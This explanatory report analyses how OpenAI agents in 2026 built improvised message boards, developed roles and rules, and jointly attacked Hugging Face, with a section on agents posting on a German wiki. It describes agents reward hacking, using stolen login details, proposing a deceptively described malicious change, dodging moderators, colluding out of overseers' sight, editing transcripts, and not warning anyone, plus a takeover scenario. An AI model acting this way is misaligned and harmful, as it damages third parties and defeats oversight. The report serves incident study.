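| Coordination, such as assignments and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

These counts are based on the label at the start of each message, so a message labelled as a question may also have assigned work. Even so, the agents evidently used the board mainly to share information and only occasionally to give each other instructions.

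### Names and labels

Agents chose their own names, usually from the name or number of their task. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841. Agents with the same task often shared a number and added different letters, as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F did. The agents had no accounts, so their names were the only way to keep track of who had said what. Wijk and colleagues at first doubted that each name belonged to one agent, but after tracing messages to transcripts they concluded that it usually did.

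A typical message began with a label for its type, such as question, offer or urgent alert. The sender's and recipient's names often followed, then the time, the text and a place to leave the answer. OpenAI describes this as a more structured protocol than agents had used before, one that let them categorise and direct messages, share files and resolve conflicting actions.

Every message also started with the same two letters, which kept it near the top of the list, above a mass of unrelated entries. The founder may have got the idea from one of those entries, which happened to start with them. Other letters from the end of the alphabet would probably have worked just as well, so the choice was a convention, like the winning letter in the naming game. It seems to have been universal. Wijk and colleagues worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the millions of entries that began differently,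 and found none that looked like deliberate messages.

Agents never agreed as fully on how to send files. An entry could hold only a short text, so they cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, which different agents numbered and labelled differently. Agents didn't all need to use the same scheme, because a reader only had to recognise the sender's.

### The founder's successor

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget left. It took the founder's name and added a new ending. OpenAI removed that ending from the published report. In its first message to the founder, the new agent asked for notes and promised credit and collaboration. The founder reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and posted a file of its own findings and unfinished projects. The new agent trusted the file enough to skip an inspection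 the founder had already made.

The founder handed over its work, but it held no formal position that it could pass on. Its own run continued, and later that day it was still testing other agents' results. No one on the board appointed the successor. The successor began coordinating on its own initiative, after noting in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should delegate instead of owning everything.

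The successor's early assignments were polite. It split one area of research three ways, kept one part for itself, suggested that a second agent take another, and asked a third to "please take" the rest. It had given out 31 assignments by early afternoon on 9 July, and eventually gave out hundreds. Ada, the leader of the Minecraft colony, got that position because it was listed first in a directory. The successor was better qualified to lead, since it had the founder's notes and enough budget left to use them.

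### How much of a hierarchy there was

The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" that Axios describes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share peaked at around 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July. The estimate is rough because it combines two different ways of deciding what counts as an assignment.

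The successor's influence reached further than its own messages because agents passed on parts of the jobs it gave them. If the successor gives a job to one agent, which passes parts of it to three more, four agents are working on the successor's project but only one of the four assignments came from the successor. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor, directly or through other agents. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

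Many agents joined the attack without waiting for an order. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that only 25 cited an assignment or the division of labour as a reason, though Wijk and colleagues had little time to check the analysis. By then other agents had taken the lead. One called JAN183411, which had made an important breakthrough in the attack, began assigning work to others, as did one called LILY. The successor sent some assignments for the attack but wasn't one of its main coordinators.

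The board had several coordinators, whose groups of followers overlapped and changed from project to project. Some agents delegated work through chains, but no single chain included everyone. The organisation may have been looser than the published account suggests. Wijk and colleagues had little time to read the results of the one scan that looked specifically for team structures, and they warn that their AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

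### Owners, recruiters, teams and lanes

The agents on the board used several recurring roles, though they had no list of them. An "owner" was responsible for a shared file or a line of work, and a "recruiter" looked for volunteers. Agents with identical tasks formed teams and called one another "exact duplicates". During the attack, agents divided the work into parts called "lanes".

Agents in some of these roles worked together on a project to find out how the test was scored. An agent called 49903 had proposed the experiments, but interest faded after the first morning. The successor revived the project and gave it a series of new owners. It told them to recruit agents that had almost used up their budgets, because an experiment could ruin a volunteer's own task. The volunteers on 10 July seem to have produced nothing useful. Early on 11 July, a volunteer called URI23816B obtained part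 of the information after about a dozen other agents had offered it suggestions or files.

The agents' roles depended on their budgets. Long-running agents could keep track of a project for days, so they coordinated and recruited. Agents near the end of their runs had less to lose, so recruiters asked them to take the risks, and some agreed because they thought they would fail their own tasks anyway. OpenAI had set the budgets to measure its models' abilities, but unintentionally created one of the main differences on which the agents based their roles.

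An agent named as the owner of a task did not always finish it. The agents' working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and the successor named an agent called US58 as the owner of the investigation into the cause. US58 tried many approaches but made little progress, and two large waves of restarts around midnight on 11 July surprised the agents. Another agent, NEWSIG, later took up the problem and built a log on the board that recorded restarts automatically.

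Teams of exact duplicates had the simplest reason to exist, because anything one member learned about the task was useful to the others. Lanes were less permanent than these teams. Coordinators assigned some agents to lanes, while other agents read the board and picked their own. When part of the attack stopped working on 13 July, an agent posted that its lane was dead.

These were real roles, unlike most of the 5,006 names in Dochkina's experiment, because they affected what several agents did. Other agents sent their results to a project's owner and asked a coordinator for permission. But most of the roles ended when their project did.

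### HOLD, VETO, STOP and owner

When hundreds of agents can change the same files, they will eventually destroy one another's work. The agents on the board dealt with this by using a few words, usually in capitals. They wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone for the time being, and VETO to object to a proposed action and try to block it. STOP meant that agents should stop what they were doing, and GO gave permission. The agents also named owners to show who was entitled to make changes.

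No software enforced these rules, so an agent that ignored a HOLD could still overwrite the file. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless found many cases in which agents followed the rules sensibly.

In one of them, an agent found that it could email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and it asked the board to consent or veto. An agent called 38148C vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). After this single objection, the first agent dropped the plan without a vote. This is fairly good evidence that a veto could bind an agent, but the first agent already had doubts. And 38148C was probably the same agent whose discoveries had made the attack possible, so its reputation may have counted as much as the rule.

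Another agent saw that many others were violating a hold but decided to keep to it anyway. It apparently treated the hold more as an obligation than as a convenient arrangement.

The rules mainly protected the agents from one another and did much less to protect anyone outside the group. One agent that had obtained login details for a cloud service noted that there were no holds on using them, and took this to mean that it was free to see what they gave access to.

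### How one agent took over another's duty

In the most detailed example of the rules at work, five agents that called one another A to E had prepared a replacement for one of the test's programs and stored it in a shared place. B owned the copy, and under the team's "single writer" rule only B could change it. Then the copy disappeared, and B didn't answer.

D had its own copy of the file and could have restored it at once, but first it tested that the copy worked. It then asked in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It noted that the team had wanted to wait, but that the consensus now seemed to favour going ahead.

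D looked for a precedent and found that C, in a similar emergency, had waited for a time before putting an approved file in place. D decided to do the same and to announce a countdown, so that anyone who objected could post a veto. Nobody posted one, and D uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing and monitor the target.

D treated the ownership rule as binding even though it delayed a repair that D thought the team needed. It also treated C's earlier action as a guide to when an exception was acceptable. Case law develops in the same way, though here there was only one precedent, applied once. B's reply matters as much as D's caution, because the exception would have led to a dispute if B had overwritten the new copy to reassert its rights.

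Imitation may explain part of this. Software teams write a great deal about emergency changes and who may approve them, and D's procedure resembles theirs. But D can't have learned from its training what C had done shortly before. It applied a general habit of looking for precedents to the group's own history.

The episode is also a limited test of the ownership rule, because B and D had the same goal of getting a working file in the right place, so B lost nothing by giving way. It would have been a harder test if D had tried to store a different file that suited its own task better.

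### Forty seconds to object

Another agent used much the same procedure as D, with a far worse result. It posted a higher-stakes proposal, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds. Other agents were busy with their own work and could hardly have read the proposal in that time, let alone assessed it. The agent noted that nobody had vetoed it and went ahead.

Silence can count as consent only if the others have had a real chance to object, and the agents seem to have had no agreed minimum waiting time. The published account doesn't give the length of D's countdown, so D may have been more considerate than the second agent or just luckier. An overseer who saw only "no veto received" in a transcript could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the plan.

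One agent had posted a HOLD, but found that another agent had overwritten its shared files anyway, so a job due to start soon would run the wrong program. In its reasoning, according to a paraphrase, it called the other agent "reckless or malign". It planned to reverse the change and post a veto. If the other agent also thought it had a right to change the files, the two could have kept overwriting each other's changes indefinitely.

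Wijk and colleagues describe frustration and complaints after such breaches but no penalties. The agents had few available, since there were no accounts to suspend. They could refuse to cooperate with an offender, but only if they knew who it was, and names were easy to fake.

### A mailbox invented twice

The mailbox was a new practice that spread as the board's single list grew so long that reading it was a chore. On the evening of 9 July, an agent called AIC71C pointed out that the list had reached 14 megabytes. It created a separate folder for its own messages and announced it to everyone, but no agent ever posted anything there.

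About five hours later, 23619E ran into the same problem and created an inbox. It seems not to have known about the first one, since it wrote in its reasoning that it might "introduce a new convention". A few minutes later it tried to leave a message in 23619B's inbox, expecting 23619B to follow a convention that only 23619E knew about. It found that 23619B didn't have an inbox and went back to the main list.

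Agents were slow to adopt inboxes. About five hours later, 23619B left a message in the new inbox, and it later opened its own. Eight hours after 23619E invented the inbox, one appeared for an agent named H3BLOSC. Seven minutes after that, another agent examined it, reasoned that such a folder would be shorter than the main list, and set one up. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found, and the copied inbox eventually held 124 entries. They counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July.

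The first mailbox was as useful as the later ones, but it failed because a mailbox is worthless until somebody else writes to it. The second may have survived because its inventor shared a task with 23619B and so had a partner with good reason to write, though it's hard to be sure from one failure and one success.

The two inventions also help to separate the explanations for organised behaviour. Both agents acted when the list had become too long to read comfortably, which suggests that incentives played a part. The form of the inventions suggests imitation, because the model had learned from human writing what an inbox is. The agent that copied H3BLOSC's inbox learned the practice from the board, which neither incentives nor imitation of human writing explains on its own.

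### From mistaken identity to signatures

For more than four days, agents relied on names that anyone could use. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. A different agent worried in its reasoning that someone might be impersonating others on purpose. The system of permissions was unreliable because anyone could post an unsigned GO.

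An agent called CDA23, which had become an important coordinator that day, announced that because of the false message, future GO messages would need a signature.

The signatures used a standard method from cryptography. An agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other under its name. For each message, it uses the secret key to calculate a signature that fits only that text. Anyone with the published key can check that the signature matches the text. Another agent posting under the same name can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

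A valid signature shows only that the sender is the agent that first published the key. It does not show that this agent was entitled to the name, so an impostor that published a key first could keep signing as another agent. It also does not show that the sender has any authority to give the order.

Signing messages spread much faster than the mailbox. The first key appeared at 07:33 UTC and the nineteenth at 09:50. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. CDA23 sent 90 of these, while three agents signed only once. Unlike a mailbox, a signature is useful as soon as one reader checks it, and everyone had just seen from the morning's mistake why signatures were needed.

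Some agents checked signatures. One verified the policy and two later messages, including a plan that asked certain agents to hold, then posted that the signature was valid and that it was holding. Another considered verifying a signature, but decided that the message looked like the work of an agent it knew and ran the script without checking. It then reported that it had acted on signed authority, so the signature had reassured it without being verified.

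### Which of these arrangements were institutions

An institution has to survive a change of members, and around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the board's agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group had ended their runs. All eleven agents that an AI analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day.

The chief coordinator's job didn't last as a formal position. CDA23 was coordinating agents on 13 July, but there is no sign that it inherited the job from the founder's successor or from JAN183411, or that agents thought there was a vacancy to fill. They followed whoever was organising something useful, so coordination was a role that several agents held at different times. The same is true of recruiting and of the lanes in the attack.

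The opening letters and the mailboxes were conventions that spread to newcomers and made the board easier to use. An agent that posted to the main list instead of a mailbox only risked having its message overlooked, and nothing suggests that other agents thought it had wronged them.

Ownership, with its holds and vetoes, has a better claim to be called an institution. Agents were already using HOLD on 9 July and were still using it on 13 July, after the mass exit. They expected one another to respect it, complained when somebody didn't, and in D's case recognised an exception with its own procedure. Enforcement was poor, as it is in many human institutions. It seems fair to call ownership a weak institution that lasted a few days.

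A serious objection is that nearly all these agents ran on the same model. "Hold" and "owner" are ordinary words in software teams, so a newcomer could have used them in the same way without learning anything from its predecessors. Ruling this out would require finding newcomers that ignored holds until they read about them on the board, or giving a fresh group of the same agents an empty board to see whether the same words appeared.

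Signing is less open to this objection, because CDA23 justified the new rule by citing a particular mistake on the board. But by 13 July the rule was only hours old, and Wijk and colleagues give no example of an agent refusing an order because it was unsigned. Without such refusals, the rule was closer to a recommendation. They found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July, adopted signatures from the earlier agents and sent many more signed messages. If the later agents also refused unsigned orders, signing would be the clearest institution on the board, but the investigation did not cover that period.

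## Why the agents followed the group, and what their overseers could see

Most agents on the July board did what the group was doing, even when the group attacked another company, though nothing forced them to. The best evidence of why is the reasoning in their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. One agent could have several reasons.

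| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts, in private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

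The model also labelled the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30, but the investigators had little time to check these labels.

The low figure for helping peers doesn't show that the other 79 agents were acting for themselves. A way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task. An agent could have wanted it for itself, the group or both, and would have got the same label in each case.

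### A mistake about the scorer

The agents were interested in the scorer because they believed, apparently wrongly, that it would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer in the wrong way. They had concluded this from the research paper that describes the test. Within hours of the board's founding, they had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task in the test without solving it, and they called an agent that had already seen its calculated answer "poisoned". As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts for this, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers they had calculated.

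An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. This probably helped the mistake last. It also explains why the group needed volunteers, since they could observe the scorer only if an agent finished its run and left behind a program that would report to the board.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Over 90% of 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many knew it was not allowed. In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often noted that their behaviour was unintended. They found none that thought the attack was a legitimate part of the test. One agent acknowledged that outside systems were beyond its scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

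One agent did refuse to take part after noticing that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, which it called malicious activity. A second agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It didn't use the key because of the ethical risks, but it went on using stolen login details. Wijk and colleagues don't explain why other agents stayed out, so some of them may also have refused on principle.

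### Giving up a run for the group

Some of the agents that joined in also risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn something, sometimes under pressure from recruiters.

An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task. Its reasoning at that point included the line "We should obey collective." Later it tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, told it to go ahead. It argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". (The investigators pieced this message together from two parts and aren't certain that they belong together.)

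KAM1196A's "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but "continuity and fairness" favoured keeping the promise. It noted that the information was highly valuable to many agents, and that its earlier error had made carrying on less valuable. It decided to go through with the experiment, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did.

By this calculation, an agent convinced that it had already failed needed hardly any concern for others to give up its run. Suppose an experiment has a one in ten chance of rescuing 300 other agents, so that it rescues 30 on average. An agent with an even chance of passing its own task should volunteer only if it values another agent's success at more than a sixtieth of its own. If it thinks its chance of passing is 1%, the threshold falls to a three-thousandth.

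KAM1196A's belief was also false, because nobody was checking how it got its answer. Wijk and colleagues describe the experiment as an attempt to bring down the program the agent was supposed to break into, but the message also seems to include a request for a deliberately wrong final answer. If KAM1196A submitted one, it probably failed a task it would otherwise have passed.

The same belief helped persuade an agent called EARLY that sacrificing its run was rational, even though it had a very large budget left. EARLY first objected that ending its run would forfeit its chance. Other agents urged it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it concluded that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". The investigators found this case late and don't know how it ended.

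Agent 53927, which had little budget left, was a clearer loss. Another agent urged it to force its working environment to restart, and it tried, although this risked a permanent crash. It announced the attempt and never posted again, and its transcript breaks off there. Within about ten minutes, the other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

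Agent 49903, which still expected to pass, behaved differently. Although it had been the first to suggest leaving programs behind to report on the scorer, it wasn't willing to risk its own run for these experiments. It prepared an ambitious program but deleted it shortly before submitting, because it estimated that the program might have a more than 20% chance of ruining the run and would help in less than 5% of cases.

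### Asking the board instead of people

Agents sometimes took their doubts to the board. One raised its plan to email a researcher there, and dropped the plan after 38148C vetoed it. 38148C had reasoned that the email would probably be unwanted, and advised the agent to get its data directly through Hugging Face. Both agents treated the board as entitled to decide the question, and neither suggested asking anyone at OpenAI. The veto protected one researcher from a misleading email but did not stop the attack.

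Another agent found a private key that its fellow agents had presumably exposed, and called for urgent containment. It sent this message to the board too.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had tried to warn people. It found between three and six that had considered telling someone, fewer than one in two hundred, but none did. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Another decided that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task.

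That second answer suggests an obvious improvement, giving agents a person or an address to report to, but it doesn't fully explain their silence. These agents had found ways onto the open internet, and the one that wanted to email a researcher to ask for data had found working access to an email account. None of the agents that had considered a warning looked for a way to send one.

### What people saw at the time

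A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and OpenAI staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

On 4 July, agents used the software-package server so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI paused some evaluations and investigated. On 6 July it moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the old message board but left agents able to make another. OpenAI approved new experiments the next day, and the founder of the July board posted its first message about a day later.

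The July board then ran for days without anyone stopping it. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, recounts that OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, after agents in a separate evaluation had used keys left in the shared cache to take control of a group of OpenAI's computers. That alarm led OpenAI to discover the attack on Hugging Face.

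The agents did little to hide what they were doing. On finding the board, one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Anyone who read that transcript would have known at once that something was wrong. The failure in July happened mainly because nobody read the evidence in time.

### Reading the record afterwards

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would have needed some thirty years to read them full time.

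The messages were also hard for people to read. The founder's first one was zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. It asked for ideas because the agent had to exploit a flaw whose output no other part of the program used. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. But the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Nothing suggests that the agents used this shorthand to keep people out. Entries on the board had to be short, and copies of the same model can easily expand each other's abbreviations.

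So the investigators handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for this. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that people took some time to notice. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to see events from the agents' side. In one case an agent had used stolen login details to propose a harmful change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the agent had the board's approval and might have thought it had the owner's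 too. The second analyst accepted the board's authority, much as the agents had.

Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the analysts lying, but doubt they would have caught it. One of the investigators half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", Mother Jones reports. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysts this time, but he doesn't expect that to remain true.

The roughly 285 transcripts that the investigators had on their second visit turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI provided records of nearly all of it. Agents had also altered small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators can't rule out other changes that they missed.

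OpenAI set the investigation's dates and agreed its list of questions, so the investigation didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model behind most of the attack and blocked access to it. The investigators therefore couldn't question the model or test any claim about motives by rerunning the agents with one thing changed.

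OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no fee, but they acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders.

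Readers would know much less without the outside analysis. It runs to 91 pages, while OpenAI's own runs to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's analysis quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

### A major warning, or a badly designed test

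The incident alarmed Cotra, who wrote in remarks quoted by Mother Jones that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not giving a probability. The earlier incidents she had in mind typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. In July, over a thousand agents pursued projects that outlasted individual runs, and some gave up their own prospects to help.

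Cotra argues that after another step of that size, agents that cooperated as well as these did, but also tried to hide from people, might keep a secret operation going inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. She accepts that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide, and she values the warning because a more careful group might not give one.

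In the newsletter *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also worries about the agents' "enlightened self-sacrifice". Clark fears that AI systems are faster than people and better at coordinating. The July board is much stronger evidence of their speed than of their coordination. Its agents overwrote one another's files and tried to get past a check that didn't exist, and they hadn't found a general way to do so by 13 July.

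The rival explanation is that the agents acted out of persistence and reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that the test's designers didn't intend, rather than loyalty to a group. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes both in its lessons about the models' conduct. Reece (2026) quotes the company as saying that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer. Reece adds that the agents seemed to influence one another, as if working together had convinced them that they could do what none could do alone.

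On this view, an agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating. Hundreds of others have the same problem and have already made progress, so joining them offers the best chance. Sharing a discovery takes only one message and may bring help in return, while warning a person would end the search. An agent that cared only about its own score would have done nearly everything these agents did. This explanation also predicts that agents would want information about the scorer, as 97 of them did.

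The idea that agents went along because they had nothing to lose doesn't easily explain the volunteers, since an agent with no reason to refuse still needs a reason to agree. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* makes this objection, noting that a reward hack fails if it earns no reward. It also cites an interview in which Cotra said that some agents had solved their tasks legitimately, had no fear of being poisoned, and helped the others anyway.

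The post attributes this behaviour to training that rewards a whole team. A comment beneath it offers a simpler explanation, that models trained to carry out instructions from other agents will also follow instructions they find in their surroundings, even at their own expense. Under the first explanation, agents should volunteer when they expect the group to benefit, and under the second, when a recruiter presses them. The commenter sees signs of both in July. The cases above support this, since 49903 weighed the benefits and declined, whereas KAM1196A hesitated until another agent insisted.

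Words such as "honor" and "fairness" in an agent's reasoning would fit any of these explanations, so they can't settle which is right. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, another LessWrong post, objects to such caution: "I will stop anthropomorphizing the AIs when you stop anthropomorphizing the humans." People do infer one another's motives from both words and actions. But the July agents' actions are better evidence than their words, and most of those actions fit self-interest combined with a readiness to help when they seemed to lose little by helping.

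If that's right, fixing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented most of the attack. The same fix would be less effective elsewhere. Agents at work will also meet tasks they can't finish by the permitted route, because of a missing password or an unrealistic deadline, and some will be able to communicate with others in the same position. They could do what the July agents did without any loyalty to one another, so the incentive explanation doesn't make Cotra's warning less serious.

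## Whether the organisation was spontaneous: other boards, training and a small replication

OpenAI's agents had begun talking to one another without permission elsewhere before the July board. On 4 September 2026, independent researchers from the Nightingale collective published about 18,000 posts that agents had left on public websites between May and early July. Most were on a German wiki, and many of the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Agents had also built a message board inside the company's systems in May. If the July agents got their habits from these earlier groups, or from their training, their organisation was less spontaneous than it looked.

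### Answers on a German wiki

The agents on the wiki had the harmless job of looking up facts on the web under time limits. OpenAI had meant them to read websites but not write on them. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the work as probably a test of hacking ability, but the questions concerned matters such as smoking rates in the United States. An agent usually had to answer five questions in turn. It might have 15 minutes for the first and, after a long break, only about a minute for each of the others, which it couldn't see beforehand.

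Many agents had the same questions but reached them at different times, so they had useful information to trade. Suppose one agent first gets a question about smoking in 1990 and then one about 2005. If it posts both, an agent that gets the same set later can look up the 2005 figure during the break and answer as soon as the minute begins.

DseWiki, where most of the posts appeared, is a programming site that people had almost stopped using. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the agents' first lists of links there to 24 May. In the week from 16 June they made about 13,000 edits and began to address one another directly. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared tips for getting round their restrictions. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names referring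 to OpenAI. Neither article describes anything on the wiki like the owners, holds and coordinators of the July board.

The agents treated the wiki's moderators as an obstacle. On 19 June an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It told the others that if its page vanished, they should try another whose name began with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last. Some agents also tried to pose as the site's administrators. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters that its operator had spent hours cleaning up after them. He thought people should not blame the AI, which in his view was only doing what its makers had created it to do.

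Searchers soon found more sites, and within days Fortune (2026) put the number at twelve. One searcher had his own AI agent look for other posts with the odd names and repeated phrases found in the known ones, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). This method can find agents that write like those on the wiki but will probably miss any that don't, so nobody knows how many boards there were.

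### What OpenAI knew

On 21 June, visitors with internet addresses registered to OpenAI began viewing the agents' pages. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The researchers conclude that OpenAI employees had found the wiki and shut the agents down. Anonymous sources told Reuters, in a story that Willison quotes, that officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. They also said attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation. The visits are good evidence that somebody at the company knew about the wiki in June, but they don't show how widely it was known there.

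OpenAI acknowledged the wiki posts on 5 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In the full statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI refers to "several internet sites" and says it had considered the episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". (Misalignment means that an AI system fails to follow human intentions.) The wording implies that OpenAI had known about the wiki and decided not to publish, though Nolan points out that the company didn't say when it had learned of it. OpenAI added that the field has no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised to propose one.

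The wiki changes the explanation of the July events, though there is some truth in OpenAI's claim that the two were similar. Even a severe critic, Mowshowitz (2026), accepts in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the wiki showed no capabilities that the July events didn't. Nine days before the researchers published, OpenAI had attributed the attack on Hugging Face to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which included impossible tasks in a hacking test. The wiki agents had no reason to hack anything, and they could answer their questions, though not easily in a minute. They still built a board and cheated, so agents evidently don't need an impossible task to build one.

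### The boards in order

The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 with those Willison gives for the wikis.

| Date in 2026 | On public wikis | Inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | | An agent stuck on a spreadsheet task leaves a file on a shared server by accident |
| 11 May | Agents make test edits | |
| 12–13 May | | An agent leaves a note asking for a missing file; others find such notes and add their own |
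| 24–26 May | Lists of links appear on DseWiki | Staff notice an agent using the board |
| 16–22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits, then stop | |
| 1–2 July | Agents post a last burst of edits | |
| 5–6 July | | OpenAI rebuilds the server, which erases the board |
| 8 July | | Agents start the July board |
| 13–19 July | | Agents turn to OpenAI's own networks |

The May board began during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file of protein data that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note saying "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI executives described this slightly differently at a security conference in August. According to Fortune (2026), they said the model had produced several copies of itself, which then worked together. That would have been close to the delegation OpenAI trains its models to do. In the written report,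 agents in separate environments discovered one another's notes, which departs further from that training.

The account of May depends almost entirely on OpenAI. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues, which METR (2026) published, focused on 7 to 13 July.

### How a habit could reach the next group

Agents can learn from messages that others have left behind, as a later set of agents did after 13 July when they found the July board and adopted its signatures. The July board can't have begun this way from the May board, because OpenAI had erased the May board. Some July agents reached the open internet and could in principle have read the wiki, but nobody has shown that any did.

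Training can pass on a habit even when every message is gone, because it makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent asks strangers for a file, gets it and completes its task. The agent is rewarded whether it found the solution itself or borrowed it, so training makes the model slightly more likely to ask strangers next time. Later agents all run on this adjusted model, though none of them remembers the exchange.

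OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the July agents. It was training the research model behind the July board while the May board existed, and its review of past runs found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

One of OpenAI's measurements complicates this. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. The run seems to have taught agents to make fuller use of the channels they found. If it had mainly rewarded them for looking for a channel, the overall rate should have risen too, so the inclination to look may have been there from the start.

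The July agents also had to work out a good deal for themselves. They stored their messages differently from the May agents, so the founder can't simply have repeated a learned procedure. One agent was astonished to find the board, which suggests that they didn't expect one. The agent that wrote the May note had been doubtful too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes its reasoning, in which it considered uploading a note to communicate, "but likely no". The July agents therefore probably carried over a general inclination to look for other agents, without any memory of a particular board.

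Mowshowitz argues, more specifically, that the July agents began every message with "zz" because of the wiki. The resemblance is suggestive, but the letters delayed deletion on the wiki, while in July they only made messages easier to find. The founder may also have copied them from an unrelated entry. Training could have passed on the prefix only if the wiki task was used to train the model behind the July board, or one that OpenAI later built on. The researchers don't know whether the task was training or a test.

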